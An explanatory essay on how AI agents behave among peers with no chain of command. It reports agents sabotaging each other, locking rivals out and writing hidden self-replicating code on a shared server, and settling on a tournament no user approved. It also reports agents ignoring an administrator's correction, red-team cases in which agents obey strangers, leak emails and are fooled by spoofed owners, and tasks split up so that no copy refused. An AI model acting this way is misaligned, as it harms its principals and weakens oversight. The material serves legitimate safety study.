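# AI agents without a hierarchy: social pressure and new institutions as remedies

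## What hierarchy means for AI agents, and where it is missing

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, acts on an outside system such as a mailbox or a database, observes the result and plans again. Companies and private users increasingly give agents work that involves dealing with other people's agents. In many of these encounters, neither agent has authority over the other. How the two should behave, and what could make them behave well, is an open problem in AI safety.

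*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that share an order record with three fields: coffee, 03-07-2026, quantity 18. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. To extend the example, suppose the mismatch comes to light in March, when no coffee arrives. The buyer's agent asks the supplier's agent to correct the record and ship 18 bags at once, and the supplier's agent asks the buyer's agent to confirm the crates for July. Each request makes sense for the company behind it, and nothing in the example determines which agent must yield.

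Two employees of one firm would take the matter to a manager they share. The two agents have no such manager, because each works for its own principal (a person or organisation), and neither principal can give orders to the other's agent. The agents lack a chain of command, a ranking that settles whose instructions an agent follows when instructions conflict.

### Subagents and peers

The most common way to combine agents today is in a hierarchy. One agent, the orchestrator, splits up a job and assigns the parts to subagents, which return their results to it. Coding products do this when they start several worker agents on parts of one programming task.

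An orchestrator uses a subagent much like a search engine, sending it a prompt and getting back a result. This arrangement contains a hierarchy, even if nobody has written it down, because the orchestrator picks the task, judges the answer and can discard it. The subagent serves no other principal and usually ends with the task, so it has no goal that could compete with the instruction. Authority starts with the person or company behind the orchestrator and should shrink at every step down. Reid and colleagues advise that each delegation pass on only the permissions the subtask needs.

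Peer agents share a setting, but none has authority over the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a post by the AI company's Frontier Red Team, says that agents work together efficiently as long as they can treat one another as tool calls, but stumble when they have to treat each other as distinct and long-lived, with goals of their own and "no clear hierarchy between them". Being long-lived matters as much as having separate goals, because a peer may bring memories of earlier dealings, promises made to its principal and half-finished work that the other agent's request would undo. An agent that receives a message from a peer has to decide how much weight to give it, a decision that a subagent taking orders from its orchestrator rarely faces.

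Language models are poorly prepared to work without a hierarchy. Developers train most of them to serve a single user, as Reid and colleagues point out, and generally do not train them to question that user's authority. A model may then treat text from another agent as an order, even though that agent has no authority over it. One result is what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies as though someone in charge had approved.

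The reverse also happens, when agents treat a correction from someone who outranks them as one more piece of evidence to weigh. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and pursue common goals for weeks at a time. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer and describes one such case in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, the group voted out an agent named Claude Code after it suffered a technical failure. The next day an administrator, who outranked every agent in the Village, explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". These field notes don't show how often this happens, and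 Kozobarich also reports that the agents usually accept human correction.

There is little evidence on whether appointing a boss helps, and it is mixed. Anthropic had swarms of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the prompt named one agent as CEO and instructed the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, but the test was weak because the models showed poor taste in game design and produced bad games under every prompt.

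Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a clearer effect in simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. (The single agent presumably also saw all the users' wishes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of divided authority.) A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results where agents shared a budget. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which puts nobody in charge, rescued more of the failures than simply running them again.

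### Three tiers of common rule

How much hierarchy is missing depends on where the agents meet. On 10 August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, published a classification written for the Australian government. It sorts encounters into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two agents in them. The coffee dispute would go differently in each tier.

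Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their goals and permissions, controls the systems they run on and can stop any of them. If the buyer's and supplier's agents belonged to two departments of one firm, the firm could decide which reading of the order holds. Even with one organisation in charge, subagents may keep running unseen after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every subagent and that agents have a time limit in case the signal fails.

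They also warn that some systems only appear to have a single agent. A company may build a service agent expecting it to talk to human customers. If a customer sends an agent or an AI browser instead, the system now includes an agent that the company neither chose nor controls.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under common rules. The participants may negotiate those rules, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. Each organisation can halt its own agents, while the operator of the shared system can slow traffic or suspend an agent from trading. No participant can intervene in another's systems. For the coffee order, a good agreement would define "delivery" and the units in advance, and name who gives the authoritative reading in a dispute. The rules create a hierarchy only for matters that the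 parties foresaw and wrote down.

Hierarchical control also tends to come late. In another of the Gradient Institute's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent checks its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company had authority over its agent throughout, but it cannot by itself undo the agent's commitment to another organisation, so its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

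In open environments, agents share no rules beyond those the public infrastructure enforces. An organisation can set limits for its own agents, shut them down and refuse to deal with others, but it cannot stop a stranger's agent. It may not even know who the stranger is or whether an agent is involved. No central body can order a shutdown across the environment. Reid and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile. An organisation can respond by tightly restricting what its agents may do, or by adopting voluntary standards with others. The second approach is known as polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate in one domain. If the two coffee companies' agents met here without a prior agreement, neither would have to yield, and the dispute would continue until one gave up or a person stepped in.

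The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its agents, and using a more capable model does not change it. In an open environment, there is still no one with authority over both the agent and its counterpart.

Most companies have not gone that far. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, and report that multi-agent coordination "by design is rare". Firms own several agents but seldom connect them on purpose. When they do, one agent typically hands the whole case to the next, and often only one is active at a time. Reid and colleagues spoke only with selected firms, so they give no percentage, and they call their findings a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

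The phrase "by design" matters in this finding because office agents that work for different employees already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, even though nobody planned a multi-agent system. Consumer and workplace products also bring agents together. Paliskara and colleagues list a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart, Slack channels where agents from different makers work beside a team, and an OpenAI product that gives each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. Agents may therefore commonly work as peers before many organisations decide to build systems that way.

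### What Anthropic thinks is missing

Researchers had warned of this before 2026. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes risks that arise between advanced agents, including miscoordination, conflict, collusion, and problems of commitment and trust. It cites work from 2006 on failures that emerge only when many systems interact, though that work did not concern advanced AI.

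Anthropic's post of 13 August 2026 argues that courts, markets and workplaces were designed for people, on the assumption that a person could see an action, understand it and stop it in time. A cancellation period of a few days, for example, protects a buyer who makes a few purchases a week. It does much less for a buyer whose agent closes hundreds of deals in an hour, each of which sets off further deals. Anthropic expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and agents, and others to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. It thinks dealings between agents could plausibly outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands what makes dealings between agents go well.

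The other half of the diagnosis concerns the models, which have learned about promises, liars, grudges and fair division from an enormous body of human writing. In Anthropic's tests, every model understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement among many sources is not necessarily evidence. But the models lacked the disposition to act on this knowledge without being prompted. A model can explain why one should check a peer's report and then accept it unchecked in the middle of a task, whereas a person who has been cheated checks the next offer without being told to.

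Experiments support the existence of a gap between knowing and doing. In one, coding agents with clashing assignments sabotaged each other's work. The explanation is more speculative. Anthropic suggests that humans acquired the disposition over many millennia in which norms, reputation and the chance of redress shaped how people dealt with each other, and that models may lack it because they learned only from records of those dealings. Its experiments measure how agents behave but do not test why, and they used only versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model.

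Two kinds of work follow from the diagnosis. One is to create environments that put agents under the kinds of social pressure that humans evolved under. Social pressure means the rewards and penalties an agent receives from others because of how it treats them. An agent that lies would lose its partners, and one that grabs a shared resource might be shut out of the next round. The hope is that models trained in these environments for long enough will develop habits of honesty and sensible suspicion that carry over to other settings.

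The other task is to redesign social computing systems, the software through which many actors deal with one another under shared rules, such as forums, marketplaces and code repositories. Their current rules assume that users are roughly human. A seller's rating is informative because the seller has one name and would lose years of business by abandoning it. An agent that can copy itself could open a thousand accounts and review its own goods, and one that can improve itself may behave very differently a month after earning its rating. Anthropic does not propose a design for the new systems and calls both tasks open problems in interaction and mechanism design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the result the designer wants.

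The most familiar remedy is a longer chain of command, which is a third option alongside social pressure and new institutions. Its supporters think every agent should answer through a chain of command to an identifiable person or organisation, so that two agents in conflict can find someone with authority to decide between them. Supporters of social pressure think developers should train agents under it until they treat equals decently even when nobody is in charge. Supporters of new institutions would rely mainly on registries, reputation systems and courts for agents, because enforceable rules can bind an agent whoever trained it. These views can be combined. Reid and colleagues, for example, want an answerable party for each agent, as well as shared identity and reputation systems for places where no single party governs.

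## How agents behave as equals, and whether better models solve it

The three remedies would be unnecessary if agents already dealt well with their equals, or if the next models learned to do so without special help. Agents do cooperate as equals when they want the same thing. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. The group, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. The forum let agents specialise and did no obvious harm. But the agents didn't depend on one another's work, and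 they had no reason to want one another to fail.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic then gave agents conflicting tasks, an idea it took from something it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had their own computer and access to a fourth machine, which ran a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the backend in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

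Nobody in this scenario means any harm. An engineer who found a colleague's program running where she had just installed her own would probably ask who else was working on the server. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents instead quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, stopping each other's programs, locking each other out of the machine and disguising their own code so that a rival would leave it alone. Anthropic describes some of the code they wrote as self-replicating malware.

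Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that they were facing conflicting orders, not an enemy. They left apologies in the project's files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program.

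The 98% describes how the runs ended, but some went badly first. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and in some runs the winner reversed its own lockout and then agreed to a truce. On a company's live server, a lockout could do damage before the models made peace. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at getting things done can also use force sooner.

Mythos Preview's reasoning in one run suggests that the decision can be close. It noted that it could revoke the other agents' access, but that this would be very aggressive and might harm "real colleagues". It weighed this against the prospect of an endless war that would make the server unusable. The older models seldom considered that the other agents might be colleagues. Anthropic attributes these models' worst escalation to a recurring inability to take others' goals into account.

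### What a truce is worth

The agents in this experiment can reach a truce that the people who instructed them may not agree with. A truce serves those people well when the agents stop and ask a person which language to use, because the choice was not theirs to make. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter among themselves. They proposed a tournament, built the backend in each language and compared the versions' performance. The Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

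No user had agreed to the tournament. A user who asked for TypeScript may employ a team that knows TypeScript and no Rust, and a performance test does not measure that. The contest was also not neutral. The Rust agent expected that Rust would probably win such a test and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but that the others would accept as fair, and it reminded itself not to be seen shopping for metrics. An agent that is good at choosing the rules of a peaceful contest can leave the other agents' users as badly off as one that wins by force.

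The tournament had some merit because it prevented a sabotage war on the server, and the users could later reverse the result if the agents told them about it. An agent that never gave way could not make peace. People who represent others also make concessions every day, but a lawyer has to ask the client before settling a case on terms the client has not approved. It would be more useful to report the share of runs in which the agents stopped early and asked a person to decide, because the truce figure also counts tournaments and truces that followed a lockout.

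Agents that share a model and a prompt tend to make the same choice at the same time, often with bad results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, Anthropic's agents all settled on betrayal. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

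In the backend experiment, it may have helped that the agents were copies of the same model, since one copy of Mythos 5 can guess fairly well what another would accept. Agents from different companies, running on different models, would not have that advantage. Nobody knows how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce with two copies of Sonnet 4.6.

### Whom to believe

To settle a conflict, agents have to decide how far to trust what the others tell them. Anthropic tested this in two experiments, which had opposing results.

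In the first, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted informants, or scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision, and nobody warns the agent that any source might be unreliable. Because the scouts' reports partly overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

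Suppose traffic moves at 20 km/h on the coast road and 30 on the hill road. Two scouts report the coast road's speed correctly, but a third reports 80. A listener that trusts all three averages their reports, gets 40 and takes the slower coast road. If it instead keeps track of who contradicts whom, it will notice after a few rounds that the same scout always disagrees with the other two, and will stop counting that scout's reports.

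Anthropic compared the models with both kinds of listener, and newer models came closer to the one that learns who lies. As the bad scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

The second experiment is a hidden-profile task, a design that psychologists have long used with human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. Suppose all four know that Ann has the better degree, and each also knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. The shared facts favour Ann, but the private facts together make Ben the better choice.

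Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts got close to 100%, so the difficulty is in pooling the facts rather than weighing them. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from chance because the shared evidence misled them and discussion did not correct the error.

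Human groups fail at this task in a similar way. People keep discussing what everyone already knows, and a person with a private fact either withholds it or drops it once the others seem to agree. For a group of agents to succeed, the agent with the private fact has to see that it matters and keep raising it, and the others have to believe an agent that contradicts the apparent consensus.

More scepticism can hurt agents in the hidden-profile task, where the one agent who disagrees has the fact that decides the case. In the scout experiment, that agent is usually the liar, so the others do well to discount claims that the majority contradicts. Training agents to distrust outliers would therefore improve their score in the scout experiment but might lower it in the hidden-profile task, and training them to be more open to dissent would risk the reverse.

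The lying scout contradicts other reports on the same fact, whereas the agent with private knowledge of Ben disagrees with the group only about what to conclude, since no one else has seen its information. A careful agent could therefore be skeptical of contradicted reports and more patient with unconfirmed ones. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so doing well on one does not rule out doing well on the other. Outside the laboratory, though, a liar can also claim to know something that nobody else has seen. Neither experiment put a liar into the hidden-profile group, where the listeners would have needed a way to check the claim or some knowledge of the speaker's past. Human institutions often provide these. Anthropic's examples include courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

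### Whom agents obey

The same trouble arises with instructions, because an agent that deals with many people and agents must work out which of them may tell it what to do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to break six agents. Each agent had an owner, its own machine, an email account and access to a chat server shared with its owner, other people and other agents. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which also did badly in the backend experiment. The other four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights are public.

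The agents had owners, but often obeyed whoever was talking to them. The two Claude agents carried out most requests, such as running commands and transferring files, from people with no authority over them, as long as the request did not look harmful. An agent named Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

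Ash also had trouble recognising its owner, Chris. A researcher changed her display name to Chris's in a channel where Ash already knew her account, and Ash compared the account numbers and refused her requests. When she tried again in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the false name. It then deleted its own memory files and gave her administrative access.

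In another case, Ash was at fault because it had named several researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them demanded amends and rejected each offer as too small, until Ash agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. This went on for more than an hour. Then Chris told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash stayed. The chain of command worked as soon as the real owner used it, but until then Ash had treated a person's persistence and distress as authority.

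Contact with other agents made things worse in some cases and better in others. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him and keep it in a file he could edit. The researcher later added new rules. Ash followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the document with another agent unprompted. In a different exchange, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a common safety policy. Nobody had told them to. Good and bad rules both spread between peers, and the agents had no reliable way to tell them apart.

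Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents also withstood many attacks, including more than a dozen attempts to trick one of them with fake system commands. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides little evidence about what agents do when left alone for long periods.

The AI Village comes closer to that. Its agents voted against Claude Code and stood by the group's decision even after an administrator had corrected them. This was the opposite of Ash's failure, which was to give way to people who pushed hard enough. Telling agents to defer more would help in the Village, but it would have made Ash even easier to exploit.

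### From one agent to a group

There is good evidence that better models will solve all these problems. In Anthropic's experiments, the newest models were the hardest to deceive, and Mythos 5 was far ahead at pooling private facts and nearly always made peace. In the game-building experiment, only the recent Sonnet 5 shared code and got most of it accepted. Opus 4.6, which ran two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, is several releases old. If the trend continues, the failures described in this section may soon disappear.

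Anthropic disagrees, concluding that coordination does not arise naturally from stronger intelligence or from good behaviour in individual agents. The claim about intelligence seems to conflict with its own results, in which the strongest model, Mythos 5, did best. But Mythos 5 presumably differs from older models in how Anthropic trained it as well as in how capable it is, and the experiments do not separate the two. The claim about good behaviour has better support, from a mathematical argument and from experiments on teams of agents.

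The mathematical argument concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from a model with one agent and one person, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent can act, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. It is uncertain how much the action would be worth to the person, and its belief about that value, *u*, has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Switching off is worth 0.

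If the agent waits, the person, who knows *u*, approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). The number β measures how error-prone the person is. As it approaches zero the person always chooses correctly, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. The agent is corrigible if, by its own estimate, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. For normally distributed beliefs, Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

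|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An unsure agent prefers to wait because the person may catch a mistake. If the agent is confident enough, or thinks the person is careless enough, it prefers to decide for itself.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit for a single agent is then 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off. The table gives what agent 1 and agent 2 expect, in that order, from each combination of choices. "Launches" means the agent goes ahead regardless of the manager's off-switch.

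| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40. But agent 1 can get 0.41 by launching while agent 2 waits. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting (−0.10 against −0.18). In the only stable outcome where neither agent randomises, both ignore the manager and launch, and both expect less than if they had both waited. Each launches without waiting because the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign.

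An agent in a group decides by the difference its own action makes, given what the other agent does. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 can launch too and move 40% of the budget from a campaign it thinks bad to one it thinks good. It expects to gain 0.38 from this, and its uncertainty has shrunk because the variance of that difference is only 0.32. The formula now puts the limit at 0.16, so the agent no longer wants to wait. By the same calculation, both launching would still be a stable outcome if each agent expected its own campaign to be worth 0.35 and the other's −0.35, so the failure doesn't depend on the agents starting so close to the limit.

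Good conduct does carry over from individual agents to a group in one case, when the values of their actions simply add up. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does, so it cancels out of the comparison, and a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. A small departure from this condition is enough to break the result. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 is corrigible alone, but if the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55 once the other agent acts, and the first agent stops waiting. Peers that share a server, a budget or a customer will rarely have effects that simply add up.

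In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example closer to two agents with separate principals. They imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. Each system does best by doing what the other does, so both outcomes are stable, and mutual fear is enough to bring about the worse one.

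These results prove that corrigible members do not guarantee a corrigible group, but they don't show how often real groups fail. The main analysis covers two agents with fixed beliefs that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, under a single overseer. Communication might let the agents agree to wait, or let one deceive the other. If the overseer never made mistakes and the agents knew every payoff, waiting would always be at least as good as acting. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already found that a designer can make several agents corrigible in particular cases by giving them suitable uncertainty about the game and about the person's rationality. The two papers are compatible because the right beliefs can make a group safe, but good behaviour by each agent alone does not show that the group has those beliefs.

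Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, looked for the same gap in working language models. They compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, on twelve tasks in which the profitable choice conflicts with the ethical one. Ten were consulting jobs, such as helping a regional bank increase its profits, modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

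With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, a language model graded the proposals against principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. In a sample that human raters also judged, the model gave single agents 0.85 out of 1 and teams 0.42. The human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave 0.72 and 0.38. Single agents more often refused a job altogether, which earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

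Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split up the work, and an agent asked only to produce a financial forecast or search the web did not consider how the whole plan would affect people. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The software teams had reviewers, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve. One agent, which had written a fairly balanced method for ranking news articles, did not mention the conflict when it approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation.

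These teams worked towards a common goal, and many had managers, so they were not peers with separate principals. This makes the result more troubling for anyone who hopes that appointing a manager will be enough. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that structure made little difference. Hierarchical teams scored slightly lower on both business and ethics.

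They also repeated the comparison with Opus 4.5 to test whether a better model closes the gap. The figures below give the difference in ethics score between a team and a single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The single agents' scores barely changed there, so the newer model improved something specific to teams. For news recommendations, it raised the scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap remained. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but this is weak evidence of good teamwork, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails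 in the right format.

Better models therefore help, sometimes a great deal, but their individual scores do not predict where. Criminals have already exploited this gap between individual and group behavior, and it has also led to accidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that no copy saw anything it would refuse. He also cites OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face and justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it. He cautions that those agents may have been misbehaving before they found each other, and that OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

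A company that upgrades its own agent cannot upgrade the other parties' agents it deals with. Anthropic's tests of conflict and group decisions put copies of one model together, so they don't show how a new model deals with an older or hostile one. Developers seldom test groups of agents before a release. By Anderson's count in August 2026, the only multi-agent tests in developers' published safety reports were Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

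## First view: extend the chain of command to every agent

Supporters of extending the chain of command want every AI agent to act on authority that an outsider could trace to a person or a company. A ranking fixed in advance would settle any conflict between instructions.

The fight over the backend shows the appeal of a chain of command. The users' wishes conflicted, so none of the three agents could have worked out the right programming language by thinking harder. Anyone with authority over the server could have ended the dispute with one message. Without such a person, the best the agents could do was make a deal that no user had approved.

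Applying a ranking also takes less judgement than weighing each request on its merits. To weigh a request, an agent has to assess the other agent's honesty, its own principal's interests and the damage a mistake would do. With a ranking, it mainly has to know who is speaking. It can get that wrong too, as Ash did when a researcher used its owner's display name, but a company can check an account number more easily than an agent's judgement.

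A chain of command also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If an agent wipes a customer's records, an investigator can ask who gave the instruction, whether that person had the right to give it, and whether the agent stayed within it. The answers usually identify someone who must pay compensation or change something. Responsibility is harder to assign when three agents agree among themselves to hold a tournament, because none of their users asked for one.

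A leader could also help with a problem specific to agents. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to one another. Copies of one model have trouble taking different roles because whatever leads one copy to a role also leads the others to it. A single agent that assigned names and projects would solve this problem, even if it were no cleverer than the rest.

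### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command as the core of that document. The 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* has five levels of authority and a bottom category with no authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
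| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model, or a default in the Model Spec | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product, or a default in the Model Spec | All levels above, and for defaults an explicit request from the user |
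| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Model Spec | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | Not applicable, unless a higher level lends it authority |

The model first collects every candidate instruction, which means the rules in the Model Spec and all unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher instruction or its evident intention, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

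OpenAI, the developer and the user can therefore all give orders. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude over users, partly because it expects developers who restrict customers too much to lose them to competitors. The list of authority levels has grown. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level had the same authority as the system level until September 2025, when the company separated them to make clear which rules nobody can override in a conversation.

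OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

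One argument for hierarchy in the new text applies especially strongly to groups of agents. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what a person really wants, or what future society should choose, replaces human judgement with its own. The model should instead raise its doubts and leave the decision to the person. A single model that breaks this rule adds one more opinion about what is good for people, but if a thousand agents that share a model break it, the same opinion could prevail everywhere at once.

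Anthropic has put less weight on rules than OpenAI. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. When agents from the two companies meet, they may have different standards for when to obey a request. A chain of command for every agent would need some agreement among developers about the ranks.

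### A request to delete a file

Suppose Dana's agent runs on an OpenAI model and looks after her team's shared folder. Omar, who works for another company, also has an agent. Omar's agent asks Dana's to delete an old budget draft and says that Omar has approved the deletion. Dana has never told her agent anything about Omar.

OpenAI's list of ranks does not include peer agents, so this message's authority depends on how it arrives. If Dana's agent reads it through a tool, such as a mail program, the message is tool output and has no authority. Omar's approval does not give it any, because he is neither the developer nor the user of Dana's agent. He can authorise his own agent to ask for the deletion, but only Dana's side can authorise her agent to carry it out.

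Omar's approval may still matter as information. If he wrote the draft, Dana might well agree to delete it once she hears that he wants it gone. But her agent has heard of his approval only from Omar's agent, which could be mistaken or lying. OpenAI tells models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and gives deleting a file as an example. Dana's agent should leave the draft where it is, tell her what Omar's agent asked and reported, and let her decide.

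Dana can change the answer by giving Omar's agent some authority. If she writes "do what Omar's agent asks about the budget files", her instruction covers the request to delete the draft but not a request to delete the payroll folder. Vaguer instructions are harder to apply. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. If Dana had only asked her agent to prepare the budget together with Omar's, it could reasonably accept a request for a different column layout, but it should still ask about deleting the draft.

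Even explicit permission has limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the 2026 version in which a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. By the same reasoning, Dana's agent should pause if Omar's agent suddenly asks it to delete every budget file at midnight, even though her instruction literally covers the request.

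A developer can also undo the ranking by accident. In OpenAI's format, every message has a role, such as "user" or "tool", that determines its authority. The surrounding software assigns these roles, not the model. OpenAI says the user role covers input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If a developer puts messages from other agents into that role without marking them as quoted or untrusted, Omar's agent gets the same rank as Dana. Her agent could then delete the file even though it applied the ranking correctly.

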